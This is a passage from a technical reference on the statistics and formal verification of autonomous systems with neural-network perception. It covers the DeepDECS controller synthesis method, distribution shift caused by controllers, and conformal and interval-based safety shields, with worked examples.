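The trials have to be independent. Frames from a single drive are not, and if errors come in runs of about ten, a recording of 3,000 frames is worth roughly 300 trials. The trials also have to resemble real use. Driving 3,000 miles in sunshine provides very little evidence about how the car will perform in snow.

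In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, at the 4 million miles a week mentioned above, would take about 16 months.

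That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it a 74% chance. A fleet much safer than human drivers can therefore easily fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that the rate is below a limit.

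The rule also shows why nobody could prove a car safe just by testing its classifier. If every wrong label killed someone, a car that produced ten labels a second at 25 miles per hour, or 1,440 per mile, would need fewer than one error in about 130 billion labels to match the human death rate. To demonstrate this, engineers would have to test the classifier on some 400 billion correctly labelled images without a single error. In practice most wrong labels do no harm, because the car classifies the object again, the controller acts cautiously or nothing is in the way. Engineers have to show how much these factors reduce the risk.

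One response to Kalra and Paddock's calculation is to count less severe crashes, which are far more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner. Their rate for human drivers was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was lower. A conclusion about deaths also requires assuming how many injuries there are for each death, and software may change that ratio. The software could prevent most low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a stationary lorry at motorway speed.

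Engineers also usually start with some evidence, such as simulations, tests on closed tracks or the record of an earlier version. A simple Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence with new results by expressing it as an equivalent number of failure-free miles, *m*. The engineers then need *m* + *n* ≥ 3/*p* instead of *n* ≥ 3/*p*. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 175 million miles, another 100 million are enough.

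Choosing *m* is difficult. Strictly, the record starts again from zero with each new software release, but it would be unreasonable to ignore a good record after a small change. However, the update that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses shows that a change to one part of the software can introduce a new fault. A company has an incentive to choose a large *m*, so a regulator should ask how the conclusion would change if *m* were much smaller.

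### When actions change the inputs

All these calculations assume that engineers know the error rate in use. They usually estimate it from a fixed test set, whose mix of situations can differ from the mix in use, which depends partly on the controller's actions. The estimated average error rate can therefore be badly wrong even if the measured accuracy is right for every situation.

Suppose that a classifier tells a car whether it has drifted from the centre of its lane. It is right 99% of the time in the centre and 60% of the time near the edge, which is rare in the training data. A good human driver records the test set and spends only 1% of the time near the edge, so the measured accuracy is 98.6%. In use, each error in the centre takes the car to the edge. A brisk controller brings it back after one correct label, while a gentle one has only a 10% chance of bringing it back after each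 correct label. The long-run results are:

| | Time near the edge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| Brisk controller | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Gentle controller | 14.3% | 93.4% |

With the gentle controller, the error rate is almost five times the test-set rate. The classifier, the car and the weather are the same in each case. An engineer who looked only at the classifier might blame the extra errors on distribution shift in the outside world, when the controller had caused them.

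In the worst case, every decision after the system's first error is also wrong. If the error rate until then is 0.1%, the expected number of wrong decisions in 1,000 rises from 1 to about 370. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for software trained to copy an expert. If the software makes errors at rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total extra cost over *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*² instead of ε*T*, because early errors lead to situations that the expert never demonstrated.

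One remedy is to test the classifier and controller together. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that does this in simulation and checks a requirement on the whole system, such as keeping a safe distance. Engineers then don't need to define a pedestrian in pixels, and the controller's own actions produce the mix of situations in the test. The results still depend on how realistic the simulated images are and how the simulated pedestrians behave.

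### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such cases. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. By contrast, a label on an ultrasound image may affect which image comes next, but it cannot change whether the current one shows a vein.

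In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as *D*(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. The quantity to minimise is the model's average loss on the data that result from using it:

PR(θ) = E[loss(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A test on old data measures the loss under a different distribution, the one that arose when the previous model, or no model, was in use.

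Companies often respond by retraining on new data. Suppose that 4% of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the true default rate. If the bank forecasts 4%, it observes 6%. It retrains the model to forecast 6% and observes 7%, then forecasts 7% and observes 7.5%. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome both approach 8%. In general, if the outcome is *a* + *b*θ for a forecast of θ, retraining converges to *a*/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* is between −1 and 1. Beyond those limits, each correction makes the next error larger.

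Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for a broad class of models. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Deep neural networks don't generally have such loss functions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will converge.

A model that has settled is also not necessarily a good one. At 8%, the bank's forecast matches the actual default rate, so it would pass a calibration test. Yet half of the defaults happen because the bank charges higher interest rates in response to its own forecasts. The bank could discover this by offering a lower rate to some randomly chosen borrowers.

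Acting on a forecast can also prevent the predicted event. If a car predicts a collision and brakes, there is usually no collision, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the car's records. A network retrained on those records could learn that the situation was harmless. Stripe deals with a related problem by letting a few suspicious payments through to see whether they are fraudulent. A car maker cannot turn off braking when a pedestrian is at risk, but it can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the braking and check whether the car would have hit someone.

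## Building a controller from measured error rates: the DeepDECS method

In DeepDECS, Calinescu and colleagues count a network's errors separately for labels that pass certain run-time checks and labels that fail them, and add the resulting error rates to a model of the machine. Software then searches for controllers that meet stated requirements in that model, a process called controller synthesis.

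The method needs a trained network, a test set that represents the conditions of use, a model of how the machine would behave if its perception were perfect, and the requirements. The main example is a goods-carrying robot that, like Fan and Lin's, moves on or waits depending on whether a network predicts a collision with another robot. It makes this choice at each waypoint on its route. The network's inputs are the other robot's relative position, speed, heading and rate of turn. A collision here causes damage and delay but is not catastrophic, so the aim is to make collisions rare.

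### Checking each label

Calinescu and colleagues use two checks. A label passes the confidence check if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. It passes the robustness check if the network is locally robust to changes of 0.05 or less in the input. An extra layer in the network determines this from a limit on how fast the scores can change.

Engineers run the same checks on the test set when measuring errors, and the working machine runs them after every new label. The controller can therefore treat a label that passes according to how often labels that passed were right in the test. Engineers can use any other check that gives a yes-or-no answer, provided it is fast enough.

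Calinescu and colleagues call a label "verified" if it passes, but a verified label can still be wrong. These are their counts for 49,000 test cases with the confidence check alone:

| True state | "Collision", verified | "Collision", unverified | "Clear", verified | "Clear", unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 2,302 | 2,786 | 180 | 353 | 5,621 |
| Not on one | 1,266 | 8,447 | 25,095 | 8,571 | 43,379 |

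About 59% of the labels are verified. The network is right in 95% of these cases and 56% of the others, so the check separates correct labels from incorrect ones quite well. With *n* checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, each with its own confusion matrix.

### From counts to probabilities

The model of the robot needs to include the chance of each possible label and check result in a dangerous encounter, and the same for a harmless one. Let *k* be the true class, *k*′ the label and *v* the check result. If *C*ᵥ[*k*, *k*′] is the count in the table and *N*ₖ is the total for the true class, the probability is

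*p*(*k*′, *v* | *k*) = *C*ᵥ[*k*, *k*′] / *N*ₖ.

A dangerous encounter therefore has a 3.2% chance (180/5,621) of getting a verified "clear" label and a 6.3% chance (353/5,621) of getting an unverified one. For a harmless encounter, the chances are 57.9% and 19.8%.

The paper's example does not follow this formula. It divides by the number of cases with the same true class and the same check result, which gives 2,302/2,482, or 93%, instead of 2,302/5,621, or 41%. The 93% usefully measures accuracy among verified labels, but it leaves out how often a label is verified. The four probabilities for each class also add up to 2, but in a valid model they must add up to 1.

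The formula divides by class totals, so it doesn't matter that only 11.5% of the test cases are dangerous. The base rate of dangerous encounters is a separate input, taken from records of the robot's earlier journeys, and Calinescu and colleagues set it at 25%. At that rate, 0.25 × 3.2% = 0.8% of all encounters are dangerous but get a verified "clear" label, and 0.75 × 57.9% = 43.4% are safe and get one. A verified "clear" label is therefore wrong about 1.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an unverified one.

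"Collision" labels are less reliable. About 82% of the verified ones are right, but only 46% of the unverified ones. However, a false "collision" label just makes the robot wait briefly, while a false "clear" label may cause a crash.

### Adding the errors to a Markov chain

A Markov chain models a system as a set of states, with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next that depend only on the current state. Each state in the robot's model records what the robot is doing, whether it is really on a collision course, and what the controller has chosen. It also includes a turn marker, which makes the robot, its surroundings and the controller change in a fixed order.

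Engineers first write the model as if perception made no errors. On reaching a waypoint, the robot finds another robot nearby with probability 0.8. If no robot is nearby, it moves on. Otherwise, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25, and the controller chooses whether to move or wait. After waiting, the robot checks again. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, each wait takes 5, and moving on despite a collision course adds 2.57. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer who knows the technique can write such a model for a small or medium-sized system within a few hours.

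Their software then adds the errors by replacing the single step to "on a collision course" with four steps, one for each combination of label and check result. The step to a verified "clear" label, for example, has a probability of 0.25 × 3.2% = 0.8%. The true state stays in the model so that the software can count collisions, but the controller's choice may depend only on the label, the check result and the robot's own state. The paper's Theorem 1 proves that the resulting model is a valid Markov chain that meets this condition.

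The robot's controller uses only the latest label. A more general type of model, the partially observable Markov decision process, would let it use earlier labels too. This might have helped in a case like the Tempe crash, where the software discarded an object's history. Calinescu and colleagues considered this type of model but found that the available tools could not handle such complex combinations of requirements.

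### Stating a requirement

The requirements are formulas in a notation called probabilistic computation tree logic. The robot's main requirement is

P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9.

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot's probability of finishing without a collision must be at least 0.9. Subject to that limit, Calinescu and colleagues seek the highest probability of avoiding a collision and the shortest expected time. These aims conflict because a robot that waits more is safer but slower.

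PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probabilities and expected times from the model. This kind of program accounts for all possible sequences of states instead of simulating a sample of them.

In the printed model, "done" marks the end of one stretch between two waypoints, but the requirement concerns the whole journey. If the stretches were independent, a controller with a 90% chance of completing each one safely would have only about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row.

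### The robot example worked through

The following figures are this reference's own calculations from the published counts, using a simplified version of the model that can be solved by hand. The assumptions are that another robot is present with probability 0.8 at each look, that a quarter of encounters are dangerous, and that each look after a wait is independent of earlier ones.

Suppose that the robot moves only if it finds no other robot or gets a verified "clear" label. When another robot is present, it gets such a label 44.2% of the time and waits the other 55.8%. It moves into danger in 0.8% of encounters. The overall collision risk, *R*, is the risk at this look plus the chance of waiting and facing the same risk again:

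*R* = 0.8 × 0.0080 + 0.8 × 0.558 × *R*.

This gives *R* = 0.0064 / 0.554, or about 1.2%. The expected number of waits is 0.446 / 0.554, or 0.81. The same method gives the results for other controllers:

| Controller | Collision risk | Expected waits | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 20% | 0 | 10.5 |
| Trusts every label | 2.8% | 0.46 | 12.3 |
| Moves only on verified "clear" labels | 1.2% | 0.81 | 14.0 |
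| Waits whenever another robot is near | 0% | 4 | 30.0 |
| Has perfect perception | 0% | 0.25 | 11.2 |

Trusting every label removes most of the risk, even though the network is wrong in about a fifth of encounters. Acting on "clear" labels only when they are verified more than halves the remaining risk, but adds about one extra wait for every three stretches.

Without the check, a controller could get the same 1.2% risk by ignoring most "clear" labels at random, but it would have to wait about 2.5 times per stretch, compared with 0.81 times with the check. It would mostly be waiting for the other robot to leave. The check reduces the waiting by showing the controller which "clear" labels to ignore.

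Every controller in the table except the one that always moves meets the 0.9 requirement for a single stretch. Over ten independent stretches, the controller that trusts every label would avoid a collision about 76% of the time, and the one that needs a verified "clear" label about 89% of the time. Both would fail if the requirement applied to the ten stretches together.

The result also depends on the assumed base rate. If half of the encounters were dangerous instead of a quarter, the controller that needs a verified "clear" label would have a collision risk of 2.9% with the same network and checks.

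### What Theorems 2 to 4 mean

A controller with perfect perception can match any controller that relies on the network (Theorem 2). In the proof, the perfect-perception controller reproduces the other controller's mistakes at random. For example, a robot that trusts every label waits in 90.5% of dangerous encounters and 22.4% of harmless ones. A controller with perfect perception that waited at random with those two probabilities would have the same collision risk and expected time.

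Engineers can use this to check quickly whether a better network could solve the problem before they spend money on one. If no controller meets the requirements even with perfect perception, a better network cannot help, and they need to change the machine or the requirements.

Theorem 3 states that the reverse is not true. If two true classes can both receive the same label with the same check result, some perfect-perception controllers have no equivalent that relies on the network. In the robot example, dangerous encounters can produce all four combinations of label and check result, so a controller that must never move into danger has to wait after every combination. It averages four waits, while a robot with perfect perception can be equally safe with an average of 0.25.

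According to Theorem 4, adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. The controller can always ignore the new check and act as it did before. Even a check that passed mostly wrong labels would be useful, because the pattern would show up in the counts and the controller could rely on the labels that failed.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities are exact, but engineers have to estimate them from a limited number of cases. Each added check takes time to run and doubles the number of cells to fill. A classifier with 200 categories of traffic sign and two checks would need 160,000 cells, most of them empty or nearly empty in any realistic test set. The search might then select a controller because of a lucky count, as can happen with repeated back-tests.

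### Searching for controllers

The robot's controller can choose at random whether to wait, so it is defined by the probability of waiting after each combination of label and check result. With one check there are four such probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers. They analysed each controller with PRISM and discarded those that broke the 0.9 requirement.

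From the rest they kept the Pareto-optimal controllers, those that no other controller in the set beats on one aim without being worse on the other. Controllers that make some choices at random can offer trade-offs between those of simple rules. In the simplified model above, a controller that moves on every verified "clear" label and on a random half of the unverified ones has a collision risk of 2.0% and waits 0.62 times on average, which puts it between two rows of the table. People make the final choice of controller by deciding how much delay a lower risk is worth.

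When there are too many possible controllers to try them all, the program EvoChecker searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. This search may miss the best controller, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because the model checker still analyses each candidate against the requirements.

### Alerts for inattentive drivers

Calinescu and colleagues also applied the method to cars that drive themselves in some conditions but need a person to take over on request. Their system monitors the driver and uses lights, sounds and vibrations to regain the driver's attention. The design of the monitoring network comes from *DeepTake* (2020), which predicts whether drivers intend to take over, how quickly they will do so and how well. Its inputs include eye movements, heart rate, what the driver is doing instead of driving, and data from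 the car. The version used here classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

An earlier version of the paper, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues' *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), gives more detail about the model. The system assesses the driver every four seconds. An attentive driver who gets no alerts has a 99.775% chance of still being attentive at the next assessment, so attention lasts about half an hour on average. Even with all three alerts on, an inattentive driver has an 80.9% chance of still being inattentive at the next assessment, so inattention lasts about 21 seconds on average. A car at 45 miles per hour travels more than 400 metres in that time.

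Each assessment adds 0 points to a risk score for an attentive driver, 1 for a semi-attentive one and 4 for an inattentive one. Alerts add to a nuisance score, and they add more if the driver was already paying attention. All three alerts together add 20 points with an attentive driver and 6 otherwise. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk score must not exceed 100 and the expected nuisance score must not exceed 6,000. The controller must also keep both scores as low as possible.

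A risk score of 100 is equivalent to 100 seconds of complete inattention. Because the limit applies to the average over many trips, a controller can meet it even if a few trips far exceed it. The scores are the designers' judgements. If they had given inattention 40 points instead of 4, the same method would probably have chosen more alerts, and the proof would be just as valid mathematically.

The controller chooses one of eight combinations of alerts for each label and set of check results. Three labels and two pass-or-fail checks give 12 cases, and therefore 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers, so the researchers used EvoChecker to search them.

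### How much the checks helped

To compare results, Calinescu and colleagues plotted the best available trade-offs between the two aims, such as safety and travel time, and measured how far they were on average from the trade-offs possible with perfect perception. A smaller distance is better. The earlier version of the paper gives these distances:

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
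| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence only | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness only | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. In both applications, a single check brought most of the benefit. A second check added less, partly because the checks overlapped. In each application, every label that passed one particular check also passed the other, so using both split the labels into three groups instead of four. The robot figures come from a version of the study that required a probability of only 0.75, but Calinescu and colleagues report the same ranking for the later version.

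They also compared DeepDECS with a baseline method that designs the controller as if every label were correct. Only two of the baseline's best robot controllers were expected to meet the 0.9 requirement, and none of its best controllers for the driver system were expected to meet both limits. The actual results also differed considerably from the expected ones.

Assuming perfect labels made the robot's prospects look too bad. Calinescu and colleagues attribute this to the network's lower accuracy in harmless encounters (78%) than in dangerous ones (91%). When 25% of encounters are dangerous, such a network labels about 39% as dangerous, so a designer who believed the labels would greatly overestimate the danger. A network that mostly missed real collisions would be worse, because the designer would then expect the robot to be safer than it was.

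The baseline is weak because it assumes that the network is never wrong, which few engineers would do. Comparing no checks with one check is more informative, because both versions include the network's error rates in the model.

Checking a label took between 0.2 milliseconds, for the confidence check alone, and 110.2 milliseconds, for both checks on the driver network. Even the longer time is negligible for the driver system, because the United Nations regulation on such cars allows up to 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. It would be too long for a camera system that produces ten labels a second, at least on the ordinary laptop used for these measurements. Finding the robot's controllers took less than an hour on the same laptop, and the search for the driver system took five hours on five processors. Engineers run this search only once, before the machine goes into use.

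### What the guarantee depends on

The most important assumption is that the test set represents the conditions of use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. The error rates in the model would then be wrong, and the controller might break its requirements without the model showing it. DeepDECS has no component that detects such a change.

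The formula corrects for a test set that has too many or too few dangerous cases, but not for one that has the wrong kinds. If most of the test collisions involve robots approaching from straight ahead and most real ones involve robots approaching from the side, the measured 3.2% could be much too low. The controller can also cause this mismatch, as in the lane-keeping example.

Even a representative test set gives only estimates of the error rates. With 180 verified "clear" labels among 5,621 dangerous cases, the 3.2% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.7%. If all the other figures were exact, the collision risk of the controller that needs a verified "clear" label would then be between about 1.0% and 1.3%. The paper describes the robot's test data as a fifth of 20,000 simulated cases, or 4,000, which does not match the 49,000 in its example. With the same mix, a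 set of 4,000 would contain only about 15 dangerous cases with a verified "clear" label, so the estimate would be much less certain. DeepDECS treats each estimate as exact, whereas methods that build on *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) and related work can allow for a range of values.

The model also assumes that errors are independent once the true class is known, so it overstates the benefit of waiting if the robot tends to repeat a mistake when it looks again. Watson and colleagues use separate error rates for each condition, which solves only part of this problem.

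Both evaluations took place in software, except that human drivers supplied data in a driving simulator. In the earlier version of the paper, Calinescu and colleagues ran the robot's controllers on simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The longer the journey, the more closely the collision rate and travel time matched the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the calculations are right, but weak evidence that a real robot would behave the same way, because the test data came from the same simulator. The simulated robots were circles moving on a flat surface, and the network had only five inputs.

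Whether the method would work well with a large image classifier is an open question. The robustness check might rarely pass, as the traffic-sign results in the 2026 verification competition suggest. By Theorem 4, such a check would do no harm, but it would help the controller little. The number of settings grows in proportion to the number of classes and system states, and exponentially with the number of checks. Calinescu and colleagues note that EvoChecker has found good approximate solutions among more than 10⁸⁶ combinations in other problems. However, their largest classifier had only three classes, and they acknowledge that larger ones need testing.

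Verifying the real network and the controller together would avoid the need for estimated error rates, but Calinescu and colleagues consider this practically infeasible for networks with thousands or millions of weights. Their method treats the network as a black box and needs only its test results, so the computation it needs does not depend much on the network's size. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues' website for the project, *DeepDECS*, provides the models, networks, data and software for adding the errors, so other researchers can repeat the work fairly easily.

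### Updating the controller while the robot works

Fan and Lin extended DeepDECS to handle test data that stop being representative. Their version, SADeepDECS, retrains the network on a mixture of old data and recent errors when the accuracy monitor described above detects a shift, or when the robot breaks its safety or time requirement. It accepts the new network only if the network is right in at least 80% of test cases. It then measures the new error rates, puts them into the Markov chain and searches for a new controller.

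Since a network cannot make predictions while it is being updated, the robot has two copies of the perception software. One labels new encounters while the other does the repair, and they swap roles when the new controller is ready.

Fan and Lin deliberately trained the first network on a narrow range of cases. They then simulated about 150,000 moves with encounters drawn from the full range throughout, and about 150,000 more with encounters that drifted over time.

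| Setting | Accuracy | Moves without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, with repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Full range, without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Drifting, with repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting, without repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |

Repair raised safety above the required 90% in both settings and took almost no extra time per move. However, the safety figures are averages and only slightly above 90%. Performance fluctuated in the drifting setting, so the robot may have spent long periods below 90%. The method can only respond after errors have accumulated, and until the new controller is ready, the robot uses one whose proof no longer applies. That may be acceptable when the risk is a minor collision in a warehouse, but it would not be when the system controls a needle or a car.

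The new error rates may also be biased, because the system measures them on data to which it has added recent errors but not a representative sample of recent encounters. This over-represents cases that the old network got wrong, so the measured rates may not match the true rates in the new surroundings. A random sample of all recent encounters would be a better basis for the new model.

Fan and Lin's predictions also show how much a proof can depend on a small detail of the model. They report a 93.51% chance of avoiding a collision with their original error rates, and 78.78% after a shift in the surroundings. A recalculation for this reference gives exactly these two figures if the model has a flaw found in the Markov chain that Calinescu and colleagues printed. When the robot waits for another robot on a collision course and that robot then leaves, the flawed model does not clear its record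 of the danger, so it wrongly counts the waiting robot's next move as a collision.

With the record cleared, the figures would be 98.7% and 79.1%. The flaw makes the robot look less safe than it is, so it does not create false confidence here. But it also makes waiting look riskier than it is, which could lead the search to a worse controller. A flaw that made the robot look safer than it is could produce a proof that an unsafe controller was safe. PRISM cannot detect either kind of flaw, because its only information about the robot is the model. Engineers can sometimes find such flaws by working out a simple case by hand and comparing the answer with PRISM's.

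## Controllers that allow for uncertain or changing error rates

DeepDECS treats a network's measured error rates as exact and constant, although they are estimates and may change in use. Later methods are designed to keep some guarantee when the rates are uncertain or change, and several use TaxiNet as their test system.

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. Researchers usually simplify the problem by dividing the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. That gives 15 states, plus a failure state for an aircraft that is too far from the line or has turned too far.

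### One average for day and night

Păsăreanu and colleagues published an early analysis of the whole loop in 2023. They measured TaxiNet's error rates on images from Boeing and combined them with the controller and the aircraft's movement in a Markov chain. They could then calculate the probability of failure without modelling the camera or the network's millions of calculations. But they used one set of error rates for all lighting conditions, and they analysed an existing controller instead of designing a safer one.

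Watson and colleagues later repeated the analysis with separate rates for bright and dark images. They considered two periods of 20 time steps each, and assumed at least a 90% chance that the aircraft started on the line and pointed straight along it. These are the highest failure probabilities consistent with that assumption:

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
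| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Average error rates throughout | 30.7% |

The average rates give a failure probability ten times too high for daylight and far too low for darkness. An airport that relied on them might ban the system altogether instead of allowing it only in good light.

The network's mistakes in the dark were also systematic. For one combination of position and heading, it gave the right label 125 times and one particular wrong label 765 times. In bright light, the counts were 475 and 39. A controller gains little by waiting for another image when that image is likely to produce the same wrong label.

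Watson and colleagues also bound the probability of failure when the order of the lighting conditions is not known in advance. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, whatever the lighting and wherever earlier periods may have left the aircraft, then the probability of failure over *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, if ε is 1%, the probability of failure over ten periods is at most 9.6%. The bound covers any sequence of the listed conditions, but not unlisted conditions, such as a wet taxiway that reflects the lights.

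### Conformal shields

A shield is a run-time component that blocks actions not shown to be safe enough. Most shields assume that the controller knows the true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replaced the network's single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. Their shield allows an action only if it would be safe for every label in the set. For example, if the set contains "left of the line" and "on the line", the shield blocks a left turn that would be safe only from the line.

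The sets come from a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest version, engineers take *N* labelled images that they did not use in training and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class. A high score means that the network did badly. To include the truth with probability 1 − α, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position

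⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*. For a new image, the set contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 images and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th-lowest score. A new image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than *q*, in which case the set contains the true class. The argument works for any network, but an inaccurate one produces large sets.

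The assumption behind "equally likely" is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old images and the new one has the same probability. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable, but images from a moving aircraft may not be, because the controller influences which images come next.

The effect is the same as in the lane-keeping example above. For example, the sets might contain the truth for 99% of images taken near the centre line and 60% of those taken near the edge. A new controller that raises the share of images taken near the edge from 10% to 40% would then lower the overall rate from 95% to 83%. A shield that blocks some actions also changes the aircraft's path, so adding one can undermine the calibration.

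Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest running the shielded system, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating. They leave it to future work to determine whether this would secure the guarantee. Each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the images collected, so the process might not converge.

They proved a risk bound only for a system with perfect perception. If each allowed action keeps the risk of failure over a fixed number of later steps to at most λ, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, then the total risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof also assumes that the shield never runs out of allowed actions. With λ at 10%, the strictest limit they tested, the bound for 20 steps is 88%, which is too high to provide useful assurance, though the actual risk can be much lower.

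In the experiments, they simulated a small wheeled robot, instead of an aircraft, on a taxiway. They took 5,500 images from random positions and used 825 (15%) for calibration. At the highest confidence level, 99.5%, the threshold *q* would be the fourth-highest of 825 scores, so a few unusually difficult images could change it noticeably.

Higher confidence made failure less likely but produced larger sets of labels, which more often left no action that was safe for every label in the set. Scarbro and colleagues call such a system "stuck". An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and alert the pilot, but a system that gets stuck at high speed needs another safe response, which their model does not include.

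### Intervals instead of single error rates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also starts from the confusion matrix but replaces each error rate with a confidence interval. For the DeepDECS robot's 180 errors in 5,621 cases, a rate of 3.2%, the method gives a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 3.7%. Two errors in 56 cases would give nearly the same rate, 3.6%, but an interval of roughly 0.4% to 12%. DeepDECS would produce almost the same controller from either count, but an interval shield would be much more conservative with the smaller sample.

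A guarantee for the whole system requires all the intervals to be right at once. TaxiNet's 16 states and 16 possible labels give 256 cells. If each cell has its own 95% interval, up to about 13 of the intervals could be expected to miss the true rate. To be 95% confident in the whole table without further assumptions, engineers can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the cells, giving each an interval of about 99.98%. Two errors in 56 cases would then be consistent with any rate from about 0.03% to 22%.

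The shield uses these intervals to update its belief, which is the probability of each possible state given all the labels and actions so far. Unlike the DeepDECS robot, it therefore remembers earlier labels. Suppose that an aircraft is either left of the line or on it, and that steering right is safe only if it is on the left. Let *b* be the probability that it is on the left before the next image. The network then outputs "left", a label it gives with probability *w*₁ when the aircraft is on the left and *w*₂ when it is on the line. The new probability that the aircraft is on the left is

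*b*′ = *bw*₁ / (*bw*₁ + (1 − *b*)*w*₂).

With single values of 50% for *b*, 80% for *w*₁ and 30% for *w*₂, the answer is 73%. In an example from Scarbro and Mangal, *b* is between 40% and 60%, *w*₁ between 70% and 90%, and *w*₂ between 20% and 40%, so the answer can range from 54% to 87%. If the shield requires at least a 60% probability that an action is safe, a controller using the single values may steer right, but the interval shield blocks the turn because the answer could be as low as 54%.

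With many states, the exact set of possible beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to calculate. The shield instead calculates a simpler, larger set that contains it. The shield can therefore block actions that are safe enough, but it never allows one that fails the test.

Let β be the required probability that each action is safe, and γ the probability that a safe action keeps the system within its safe states for one step. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. The intervals contain the true error rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee also requires the system to start in a safe state, move as the model predicts and always have an allowed action.

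For TaxiNet, γ is 1, so a β of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps safely. A 90% guarantee would require a β of about 0.995. In simulations with a β of 0.95, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs, so the guarantee was correct but very loose.

These intervals are less likely than conformal sets to become invalid when the controller changes, because they describe the errors in each state separately, so it doesn't matter how often the controller visits each state. They allow for having too few images but not for having unrepresentative ones, so a million daytime images would give very narrow intervals that were wrong at night. They also don't solve the problem of errors that come in runs.

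### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, the error rates came from real taxiway images. Obstacle is a grid of 50 states in which a vehicle must avoid obstacles but can receive only three different observations. CartPole has 82 states and involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. Refuel has 344 states, and its vehicle must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, although it cannot directly observe whether it has any left.

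They compared the interval shield with a simpler version that updates one belief from single error rates. These are the results over 200 runs each, at the setting that gave each shield its fewest failures:

| Task | Error rates used | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Single values | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Obstacle | Intervals | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
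| Obstacle | Single values | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| CartPole | Single values | 1.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Refuel | Single values | 0% | 84% | 16% |

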